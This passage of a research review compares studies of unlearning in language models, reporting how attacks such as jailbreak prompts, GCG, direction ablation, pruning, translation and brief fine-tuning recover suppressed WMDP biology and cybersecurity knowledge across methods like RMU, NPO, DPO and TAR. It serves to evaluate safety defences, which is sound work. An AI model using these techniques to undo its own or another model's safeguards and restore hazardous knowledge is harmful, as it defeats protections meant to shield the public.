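Lynch, Guo and their co-authors tested only one model, Who's Harry Potter. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made it in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion weights, on text in which generic content replaced anything particular to the Harry Potter books. The tests measured success with a score called Familiarity. The model continues a passage set in the Harry Potter world, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3 for details that suggest knowledge of the books. A grade of 3 counts as 1, a grade of 2 as 0.2 and lower grades as 0, and the score is the average. Who's Harry Potter scored 0.09, 77% below the original Llama-2, which must have scored about 0.39.

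Four of the tests were attempts to raise this score again. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't help, since both models got worse and the unlearned one still scored lower. Two jailbreak prompts produced modest gains. Putting a summary of the series, or the opening lines of the first book, before the passage also raised the score. Part of that gain may be copying, because the summaries mention Hogwarts, Voldemort and the main characters, and such names raise Familiarity.

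In the fourth attempt, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on excerpts from the first three books. They used 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the whole series. The longer run brought the unlearned model close to the original model's starting score, but the original stayed ahead when given the same training. This result is hard to interpret because a tenth of the books is enough text to teach a model something about Harry Potter, whatever it knew before.

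The strongest evidence against forgetting came from tests that did not use the Familiarity score. Lynch and colleagues tested both models on 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4. The unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer questions, and the gap between them was much smaller on two-option questions. Eldan and Russinovich's method had mainly trained the model not to write Harry Potter words, and a model can choose between A and B without writing any. Linear probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions and slightly less accurate for hard ones.

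Instructing the original Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, but less than unlearning did. Unlearning also damaged related knowledge, lowering Familiarity in four of five neighbouring domains, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

The same model therefore looks well unlearned on one score and hardly unlearned on another. The study covers one method on one model, so we can't tell from it whether other methods would fail in the same way.

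### Unlearning against ordinary safety training

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning does anything to hazardous knowledge that ordinary safety training does not. Earlier work had shown that safety training leaves the knowledge in the model. If unlearning removes the knowledge, techniques that undo refusals should fail to recover it.

They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, an NPO model of their own, and a model they trained with DPO to represent safety training. NPO needed a retain loss because the model collapsed without one. For DPO, they used an OpenAI model to write questions from the WMDP papers, then trained Zephyr to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct answer. In their later comparison, Fan and colleagues instead classified DPO as a refusal-based unlearning method.

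The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio in percent, with the recovered share in brackets. The original model scored 64.4.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Direction ablation | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
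| Enhanced GCG | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| MMLU, no attack (original 58.1) | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Attacks that undo refusal training also work on unlearned models, so Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning and refusal training are not fundamentally different. However, every attack except the logit lens recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained model, and every attack recovered less from the NPO model. Łucki and colleagues read NPO's result as a sign of "deep unlearning", but note that NPO also reduced the model's general ability. That loss can't be the whole explanation, because the DPO model lost even more on MMLU and the attacks still recovered more from it than from the NPO model.

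Shankar and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that direction ablation restored biology accuracy to 64.7%, matching the 64.4% before unlearning. Both numbers are in the paper, but the survey omits that they hold only for RMU. The same attack brought accuracy to 45.1% for NPO and 50.7% for DPO. The RMU figure also depends on having the original model for comparison. Without it, the best result against RMU was 54.6%, which recovers about 72% of the lost accuracy. The 0.3-point excess over the original model is about four questions out of 1,273, too few to be meaningful.

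Pruning between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights restored 70% of the lost accuracy for RMU but only 31% for NPO, although Shankar and colleagues also write that these weights carry the entire unlearning effect. Pruning restored at least ten points on biology, but on WMDP-Cyber it moved NPO only from 32.7% to 33.1% and DPO from 33.5% to 33.6%, contrary to the survey's claim that it always restores at least ten.

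RMU's weakness to direction ablation fits the way it works. Li and colleagues had changed only three neighbouring layers, and removing the direction at those layers was enough to recover all the lost accuracy. Removing it at only the last of the three brought accuracy to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, removing the direction at any single layer brought accuracy to at most about 38%, so these methods seem to spread their effect through the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) repeated the attack on eight methods related to RMU that use different target directions, and took the direction to remove from cybersecurity text. Biology accuracy still recovered to between 59.3% and 64.1% in seven of the eight. The exception was a model whose MMLU score under the attack was only 36.9%.

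Fine-tuning needed very little data. Ten ordinary biology examples from the retain set brought RMU to 61.6%, DPO to 57.0% and NPO to 52.7%, and lowered MMLU by less than two points. The paper's abstract calls these examples unrelated, though both they and the test cover biology. For NPO, fine-tuning on ten harmless examples recovered more than fine-tuning on five hazardous ones, so the table understates how much an attacker can recover. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully, so NPO's advantage is that an attacker needs more data.

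Some of these numbers are less precise than they look. The appendix gives a second result for the direction-ablation attack on DPO, 56.1% instead of 50.7%, so a five-point gap between two methods may reflect the set-up. The format of the questions also affects the scores. An early DPO model, trained only on conversations in the chat format, scored 28.7% on questions in that format and 46.8% on questions outside it, so testing it in the chat format alone would have suggested near-perfect forgetting. Łucki and colleagues responded by training on both formats.

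### Rephrased questions and ordinary web text

Most of those attacks require a copy of the model. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024), Doshi and Stickland focused instead on attacks that change the question. They tested RMU and LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain text. They applied both methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP and a new task of forgetting all of the biology on Wikipedia.

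Doshi and Stickland put five solved questions from an unrelated subject before the test question, and repeated this with 17 different subjects. They also tried about 25 rewordings, including a poem, a conversation, plainer vocabulary and translations into eleven languages, and reported the highest-scoring variant. They write in their introduction that such changes raised accuracy by up to 1,750%.

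That percentage is relative to the unlearned model's score, which was almost zero. LLMU had cut Llama's accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 46.6% to 1.0%, and translating the questions into Farsi raised it to 17.8%. The gain is 16.8 percentage points, or about 37% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. The rounded scores give an increase of 1,680%, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones. Even after this increase, the largest in the paper, the model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

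The 1.0% score is far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test because Doshi and Stickland count a reply that picks no option as wrong. They also report accuracy on only the questions that the model answered, and the two figures together imply that Llama with LLMU answered about 2% of the cybersecurity questions in English and about 38% in Farsi. When it did answer, it was right 51.4% of the time in English and 46.8% in Farsi, close to the original model's 46.6%. The English figure is based on only about 40 questions, and the questions that a model still answers may be easier than the rest. Even so, translation seems to have raised the score mostly by getting the model to answer at all.

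Llama with RMU, by contrast, was right 29.6% of the time when it answered the original WMDP-Bio questions and 30.4% of the time under the most effective prompt variant. The variants got the model to answer more often, but its answers were little better than guesses.

The last experiment was more damaging. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, for 1,000 steps, and found that 100 steps were usually enough. The results for WMDP-Bio, in percent:

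| | Original | Unlearned | Best prompt variant | After web-text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |

Both methods would have looked moderately robust if tested only with prompts, but a short run of ordinary training undid them almost completely. However, LLMU had badly damaged some of these models, and fine-tuning can repair such damage. After LLMU unlearned WMDP, Zephyr's perplexity on web text, where higher is worse, rose from 7.9 to over 30,000. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model, badly damaged by gradient ascent, whose general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5% during a relearning attack, and attributes the model's 16.5-point gain on the forget set to partial repair. Repair could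 explain why Doshi and Stickland's models became fluent again, but it can't explain why their biology scores matched the original's, since a repaired model with no biology left in its weights would still have to guess.

Web text does contain some biology, though, so a determined critic could argue that the training taught the model some of the knowledge it recovered. This objection is stronger for relearning on the forget set itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations teach the model substantial new information, making it unclear what the model still knew before the attack.

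### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already published a design that meets this objection in October. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the fact only if

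I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the right answer were 1949, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, so that learning some doesn't help in guessing the rest. The developer unlearns all of them. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and tests it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning removed the facts, the test score should stay near chance, because neither the weights nor the fine-tuning facts contain the answers. But fine-tuning may restore the answers if unlearning only trained the model not to output facts of this kind.

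The attacker's training data contain nothing about the tested facts, so any gain on those facts must come from knowledge already in the weights, not from re-teaching. The attacker can therefore train heavily, on 628 facts for up to six passes, without weakening the evidence that the knowledge was still there.

The argument depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger chose their four datasets with this in mind. They cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to 785 by discarding near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. They built a second set from twentieth-century events and their dates, and a third from MMLU subjects grouped so that the groups share little content. The fourth, called Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random years of birth, which they had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. They could check independence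 directly only with these invented facts. When they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on four fifths of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance.

Deeb and Roger ran three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: GradDiff, RMU, and RIA (random incorrect answer), which trains the model on statements that contain the wrong options. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by disrupting the model's answers in only one format. They counted only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge.

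For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88%. The definition behind this number is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. The abstract describes the 88% more loosely, as a share of the accuracy before unlearning. It also differs from the recovered share that the table for Łucki and colleagues uses, because it doesn't subtract what the unlearned model could already do. Suppose that the original model scores 64%. A rate of 88% then means that the attacked model scores about 56%, but a model that knew nothing and guessed would already have a rate of 39%. Measured from chance, 56% is roughly four fifths of the original's knowledge. This is still a large majority, and 88% is the lowest figure across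 the methods and the three sets.

Deeb and Roger chose the best of six learning rates and the best of six passes by accuracy on the held-out facts, which raises scores slightly. They did this for both the unlearned and the original model, and a gain of a few points could not explain a rate of 88%. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge had dropped to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the dates.

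On the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate stayed high, but the rates for GradDiff and RIA fell below 35%. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the attacked GradDiff and RIA models must have scored below 35% on the held-out birthdays, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen any. These two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make benchmarks such as TOFU too easy for the methods tested on them. The evidence for this comes from one dataset and is fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates, and replacing them reversed the result for GradDiff and RIA.

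A low score on the held-out facts would not prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that unblocking one does nothing for the others. To test whether the attack would work against finer hiding, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was still in the first half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten dropped to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. The attack brought the hidden ones back to 83%. They note that results from an artificial case like this may not carry over to natural ones. The design also can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because a skill can't be divided into independent pieces.

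Other researchers have since adopted the split, and their results suggest that it can reveal differences between methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that RMU's accuracy on held-out dates rose from 33.0% to 64.3% under the attack, against 68.4% for the original model. A combination including the paper's own technique rose only from 22.8% to 26.4% on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.0%.

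### Where the four studies do not line up

RMU is the only method that three of these studies have in common. In all three, fine-tuning on five hazardous abstracts, general web text or a separate set of facts restored most of what RMU had suppressed. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single result because the studies used different data and scoring.

Accuracy figures are hard to compare across these studies, even for the same model. Łucki and colleagues and Doshi and Stickland both tested the RMU version of Zephyr released by Li and colleagues on the same WMDP-Bio questions. Before any attack, Łucki and colleagues measured 29.9% accuracy, while Doshi and Stickland measured 14.6%. The figures probably differ because Łucki and colleagues always take the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, while Doshi and Stickland mark a non-answer as wrong.

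The four studies also could not rank the methods. Together they covered Eldan and Russinovich's procedure, RMU, NPO, DPO, LLMU, GradDiff and RIA, but no study tested more than three. NPO was the most robust method in the only study that included it, where the attack used five examples from the forget set. In another study, an attack that used 628 facts and a search over learning rates recovered nearly everything GradDiff was meant to remove. These results don't show whether NPO is more robust than GradDiff or just faced a weaker attack. The studies left out hardened methods, except that Deeb and Roger tried their attack on one model built to resist harmful fine-tuning and recovered as much as they did from an ordinary model.

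All the main experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, and the results may not carry over to larger models. Both the attacks and the unlearning might behave differently at larger sizes. When *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* applied a variant of RMU to Qwen3-32B, a model about four times as large, the unlearning had so little effect that the paper classed it as having done nothing.

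## Eight methods against eleven attacks on one model

Ranking the methods requires applying many of them to the same model and attacking each result in the same ways. Che and colleagues published such a study, with eleven attacks, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. An earlier workshop version by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, tested eight methods against ten attacks.

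Che and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GradDiff, RMU, RMU+LAT, RR, ELM, TAR and two methods new to this comparison, RepNoise and PB&J. They first tuned the settings so that unlearning would progress gradually and end with a high unlearning score. They then saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each method's training, 64 in all, and added a TAR model released by TAR's developers. The 65 models therefore include mild and severe unlearning by each method. The main results table shows only the highest-scoring checkpoint for each method.

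The five prompt attacks were the hand-written preface, PAIR, BEAST, GCG and AutoPrompt, an older search that also uses gradients to choose tokens. The six tampering attacks were pruning, perturbing the activations at the embedding layer, perturbing them at layer 5, and three kinds of fine-tuning. The first kind updates all the weights on biology text. The second uses the same text but trains only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The third uses LoRA on Wikitext.

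Every attack had to be universal, meaning that one string, one vector or one set of altered weights had to work for all questions, so that a gain reflected knowledge and not a forced answer. Che and colleagues developed the prompt and activation attacks on 64 questions held out from WMDP-Bio, about 5% of the test. This requirement makes the attacks weaker. Someone who tailored a prompt to each question might get more out of the model, so the prompt results below probably underestimate what prompts can extract.

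### RepNoise and PB&J

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise for a different problem. They wanted to release a chat model that refuses harmful requests and make it hard for anyone to fine-tune the refusals away. Their loss has three parts:

R + α · N − β · A

R is the ordinary training loss on harmless text and A is the same loss on harmful text, so subtracting A amounts to gradient ascent. N measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. If those activations looked like noise for every passage, they would carry no information about the text, and the later layers couldn't use them to produce a harmful answer.

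That argument applies to the model as it stands, but an attacker will change it. To account for this, Rosati and colleagues start from an approximate formula for the probability that training reaches a given set of weights within a given number of steps. They derive from it that the safest starting weights are those whose activations hold the least information about harmful inputs.

RepNoise did well in its developers' own tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates, and scored the resulting models' answers with a harmfulness classifier. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the model with RepNoise reached only 0.12 or 0.13. Most of the protection seems to have come from the noise term, since a version without it ended between 0.70 and 0.77.

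PB&J (PullBack & proJect) also changes activations, but by projection, the operation that direction ablation uses as an attack. It looks for the projections that most reduce performance on the forget set while changing the model's outputs on a broad retain set as little as possible. Che and colleagues ran it for eight rounds on layers 3 to 6.

### What the attacks recovered

The table is sorted by recovered share, calculated here from the table's rounded accuracies using the best tampering attack. Che and colleagues did not calculate these shares. The first three columns of numbers are WMDP-Bio accuracy. The lowest possible MT-Bench score on this scale is 0.1.

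| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | Unlearning score | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | n/a | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
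| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

Prompt attacks recovered little. For five of the eight methods, the best of the five prompt attacks added only one or two points, which could be chance. The best attack added seven points for RMU+LAT, eight for RMU, and 14 for ELM, or about 30% of what ELM had lost. ELM may be more vulnerable because it trains the model to answer as a novice would, and a prompt can suggest a different role, but nobody has tested this.

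Che and colleagues also dropped translated questions, which failed as consistently as prompts filled with examples. Translation had not helped Lynch and colleagues either. Doshi and Stickland saw a gain from Farsi, but it came mostly from questions the model had left blank, and a test that always counts the most probable letter as the answer would not show such a gain.

Fine-tuning on biology text was far stronger, even though no run used more than 400 passages. It brought every method except TAR to at least 0.57. The passages probably didn't just teach the models the answers, because the same attacks moved the original model only from 0.70 to 0.71 (first row), so the passages held little that was both new to Llama and useful on the test. They could still have retaught facts that the original model knew and an unlearned model had lost. But for that to explain the recovery, a few hundred passages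 would have to cover most of what 1,273 questions ask about.

Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikitext also change the weights but did not have this effect. Their patterns of success were much like those of the prompt attacks that use no gradients. The Wikitext result is unsurprising, since Wikitext was also the retain set.

The tampering column probably understates the worst case. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on the WMDP forget set in some runs and on ordinary biology papers in others, and report averages across the two. One of the nine individual fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy by more than ten points, compared with the eight in the table. In that run, TAR's recovered share would be at least 24%. The other methods may have similar gaps between their average and worst runs.

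### Why the best score did not go to the most resistant method

RR has the highest unlearning score, 0.96, but fine-tuning restored 91% of what it had suppressed. RR and RMU both scored 0.26 on WMDP-Bio before any attack. RR has the higher unlearning score only because its weighted general ability fell by 0.01, compared with 0.06 for RMU. The unlearning score doesn't take attacks into account. After Che and colleagues fine-tuned the two models, RR's WMDP-Bio score rose to 0.66 and RMU's to 0.57, a gap too large to put down to chance on a test of this length.

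The table also shows each method at the checkpoint that had forgotten the most for the least damage, and a later, more damaged checkpoint might have resisted better. Among the six methods that left the model fluent, the two with the best unlearning scores, RR and ELM, also regained the most removed knowledge under attack. Six methods are too few to establish that gentler edits are less durable, but there is no sign in the table that a high unlearning score predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

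Which of the two methods looks better depends on what the attacker can do. Against prompts alone, RR stayed at 0.28 while RMU rose to 0.34. These results favor RR for a company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning, and RMU for one that publishes its weights, though 0.57 is a poor result for a method meant to remove knowledge.

The ranking of the other methods is much less certain. Five of them (RMU+LAT, PB&J, RepNoise, RR and GradDiff) ended between 0.64 and 0.67 under the best tampering attack, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Their recovered shares range from 84% to 93%, but much of that spread comes from their different scores before the attack. RMU+LAT began at 0.32 and GradDiff at 0.25, so GradDiff had more to recover. The table supports the conclusion that RMU did somewhat better than the other fluent methods, that the attack recovered everything ELM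 had removed, and that the rest are close to tied. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not help in this comparison.

Differences in training also confound the comparison. Che and colleagues followed each method's original implementation, so they used LoRA for GradDiff, ELM and RR and changed the weights directly for the other five. The three LoRA methods have the three highest recovered shares. Changes made through a small set of added weights may be easier to override, in which case the ranking partly reflects the training technique rather than the forget loss. RMU doesn't fit this explanation well, since it changed the weights of only three layers and still held up better than RepNoise, which changed all of them. Training the same method with LoRA and with direct weight changes would test the explanation.

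### The two methods that broke the model

TAR and GradDiff are special cases because neither model could write usable text, and both scored barely above the minimum on MT-Bench. Each was the checkpoint with the best unlearning score among the eight or more its method produced. Since the settings were meant to produce gradual unlearning, the low MT-Bench scores suggest that neither method ever removed much biology knowledge while leaving the model usable.

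Damage did not protect GradDiff from fine-tuning, so damage alone can't explain TAR's low recovered share. TAR's training against simulated attackers probably contributed too. At each step of that training, Che and colleagues simulated 16 steps of fine-tuning, which is close to the length of several attacks they later used on TAR, so its resistance may be partly specific to short attacks.

### RepNoise's two sets of results

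RepNoise is the clearest case of a method that did well in its developers' tests and badly here. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 10,000 examples and saw almost no return of harmful behaviour. Che and colleagues used a few hundred passages and recovered 88% of the lost accuracy. Inexperience with the method is an unlikely reason, as Domenic Rosati, the first author of the RepNoise paper, is also an author of the comparison. (So is Rohit Gandikota, who led the work on ELM, which did worst of all on recovered share.)

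A better explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. Rosati and colleagues tested whether the model would write a harmful answer, and a model that fails to write one can still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question. Che and colleagues also tuned RepNoise for its unlearning score, which doesn't measure resistance, and ran it on Llama 3, while Rosati and colleagues' main tests used Llama 2. The data don't show which of these differences mattered most.

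### An attack that most of the team could not see

All five prompt attacks were public, so Che and colleagues also tested a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, to see whether their results would carry over to an attack that the people building the defences had never seen. Authors affiliated with the institute acted as a red team and knew how the attack worked, while the other authors, the blue team, had no access to it. The red team ran it on the unlearned models with the same data and universal set-up as the other prompt attacks. The attack's workings remain private.

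Tampering results could mostly have warned a developer about the five public prompt attacks. Across the 65 models, the success of activation perturbations, pruning and Wikitext fine-tuning rose and fell with the success of the prompt attacks. To estimate an upper limit on the success of prompt attacks, Che and colleagues took the better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning, which did at least as well as the best public prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

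The institute's attack was harder to predict. Only the results of pruning and Wikitext fine-tuning still clearly tracked its results, and biology fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models instead of 64. On the other five, a developer who treated the biology fine-tuning result as the worst case would have been too optimistic.

These correlations are weaker evidence than 65 independent data points would provide, because eight checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another. The effective number of independent cases is closer to eight, and Che and colleagues say they use the p-values only for geometric intuition. They also weighted each model by its unlearning score so that broken models would not dominate the correlations.

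Che and colleagues also tested how well results from a few attacks could predict the worst result from any prompt attack on a model, this time counting the institute's attack as a prompt attack. They fitted the prediction on seven methods and checked it on the eighth. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest gain. The gain might be larger for an attack unlike the public ones, since the two strongest public attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are similar to each other. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack result.

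Fine-tuning also gives a very loose upper bound on what prompts can recover. For RR, fine-tuning gives 0.66, while the best public prompt reached 0.28. From the 0.66, a developer who keeps the weights private can tell that the knowledge is still in the model, but not how likely anyone is to extract it with prompts. The bound is also little help in choosing between methods, because nearly all of them end up in the same narrow range under fine-tuning.

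### One model, one subject, one format

Che and colleagues derived every model in the study from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and acknowledge that other models may behave differently. They accepted this limit in exchange for depth, and they have released the 64 models they trained so that others can attack them. They also tested each method in one tuned configuration, so a method poorly suited to this model or these settings may look worse than it is.

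The study also covers only one subject. A second set of experiments comes closest to testing another. It uses nine ready-made variants of the same Llama model, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with anything. The attacks tried to get the models to comply, and a separate grader scored the answers. Tampering succeeded against every refusal-trained model, including versions built with RR, TAR and latent adversarial training. This extends the result from hidden knowledge to trained refusals, but the experiments did not test unlearning in other subjects, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

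The refusal experiments also included Cascade, a multi-turn attack developed privately by the company Haize Labs. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's but did not generally exceed them, so fine-tuning was a less reliable upper bound for a multi-turn attack. With only nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the ordinary prompt attacks. All eleven attacks in the unlearning experiments took a single turn.

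The accuracy figures all come from multiple-choice questions. MT-Bench tests whether an unlearned model can still write, but the table gives those ratings for the models before attack. ELM's 0.71, for example, means that the model picks the right letter as often as the original does, but not necessarily that it could explain the answer. Other biology tests may also give different results, since the institute's separate biology evaluation correlated only moderately with WMDP-Bio accuracy. Even within WMDP-Bio, the attacks are less independent than their number suggests, because three factors account for 89% of the variation in their success across the 65 models.

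## Twelve methods under relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and adversarial prompts

Che and colleagues used many attacks but scored every attack on the unlearned models by multiple choice. Fan, Wang and colleagues ran fewer attacks on more methods, and scored the models' written answers as well as their multiple-choice answers. They released the comparison in October 2025 and revised it for WSDM 2027, a conference on web search and data mining. Both studies started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and removed the biology in WMDP, so they differ mainly in their methods, attacks and scoring.

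Most of the twelve methods had previously been tested little for resistance to attacks. Fan and colleagues listed the robustness tests in the paper they cite for each method. The papers for GradDiff, NPO, DPO and IDK+AP did not test robustness, and only those for NPO+SAM and RMU+LAT tested against both weight changes and adversarial prompts. The list omits tests by other researchers, such as Łucki and colleagues' attacks on NPO and DPO.

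Relearning used up to 400 forget-set passages, nearly as many as the unlearning itself used. The procedure comes from *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), in which a single pass over only 20 to 60 passages was enough to make a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO give harmful answers again. The unrelated fine-tuning followed *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The adversarial prompts came from Łucki and colleagues' enhanced GCG.

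Three of the five divergence-based methods come from the researchers' own group. Fan led the papers on SimNPO and NPO+SAM, and Wang led the one on NPO+IRM. The researchers searched over method-specific settings for those three and for NPO, DPO and IDK+AP, but used Che and colleagues' settings for the other six methods. Che and colleagues had tuned those settings on the same model, but for the unlearning score, which doesn't measure resistance to attack.

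### What the models write after unlearning

Entailment scores, which rate the written answers, ranged widely across the methods.

| Model | Family | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 0.70 |
| ELM | refusal-based | 0.38 |
| DPO | refusal-based | 0.24 |
| RMU | representation-based | 0.16 |
| IDK+AP | refusal-based | 0.07 |
| NPO | divergence-based | 0.02 |

The "open-ended" test is less open than its name suggests, because the prompt still lists the four options and the two sample answers show the model that it should reply with a letter and the text of that option. A model that knew nothing but followed this format would score about 0.25. The original model's 0.70 also matches the multiple-choice accuracy that Che and colleagues measured for it, which is expected if the two tests measure much the same thing in an undamaged model.

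Ignorance alone can't explain a score far below 0.25, which is about what random guessing would produce. NPO scored 0.02, so it almost never gave a correct option, even by luck, which fits its tendency to repeat meaningless fragments. RMU's 0.16 suggests a milder version of the same problem. IDK+AP's 0.07 is expected from a model that mostly declines to answer. DPO's 0.24 could come from guessing or from a mixture of refusals and correct answers, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

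ELM is the only one of the five unlearned models that clearly beats guessing. It scores 0.13 above the 0.25 expected from guessing, which is only about 29% of the original model's 0.45 margin. If ELM sometimes declines to answer, it retains more of the original's knowledge than this.

The broad pattern held under the two other judges, so it is unlikely to come from one judge's bias. But GPT-4o-mini scored the original model eight points lower, a difference as large as the gap between RMU and DPO. The ordering of those two methods is therefore uncertain, though the gap between NPO and ELM is reliable. All three judges scored answers to the same prompts, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different prompt would have drawn out more of the unlearned knowledge.

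The paper describes DPO as the best of the refusal-based methods at open-ended forgetting, but in its results IDK+AP has a much lower score, which indicates more forgetting. DPO's advantage is that it does less harm to general ability. Its results on following instructions and on school mathematics stayed close to the original model's, while IDK+AP's general ability fell sharply. Fan and colleagues blame the IDK+AP loss, which directly raises the probability of a refusal, whereas DPO only trains the model to prefer the refusal to the true answer. They tested this by running DPO for a few passes before switching to IDK+AP. The combination kept more general ability and still unlearned effectively, which supports their explanation.

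NPO appears to match RMU on general ability when scores are averaged over three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, a mathematics test, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On MMLU alone, however, NPO scored 0.46 and RMU 0.60.

Considering both forgetting and general ability, Fan and colleagues rank the representation-based family first, the refusal-based family second and the divergence-based family last. The best methods in these families were RMU, DPO and SimNPO, respectively.

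### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning

Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning both restored some of the biology knowledge that Llama had lost, and relearning usually restored more. The families of unlearning methods differed in how well they resisted the two.

| | Relearning | Unrelated fine-tuning | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO | more resistant than the other families | can be less resistant than representation-based methods, as NPO is against RMU | fairly resistant |
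| RMU, RR | less resistant | more resistant | vulnerable |
| ELM, DPO, IDK+AP | ELM and DPO less resistant | DPO the best of the three | from almost no resistance (ELM) to almost no loss (IDK+AP) |
| NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, TAR | better than the unhardened method | better than the unhardened method | better than the unhardened method |
| RMU+LAT | no consistent gain over RMU | no consistent gain over RMU | no clear gain over RMU |

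To test whether the contrast depends on Llama, Fan and colleagues repeated the two kinds of fine-tuning for NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion weights. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means more resistance. The last row shows each model's ability at school mathematics after unlearning.

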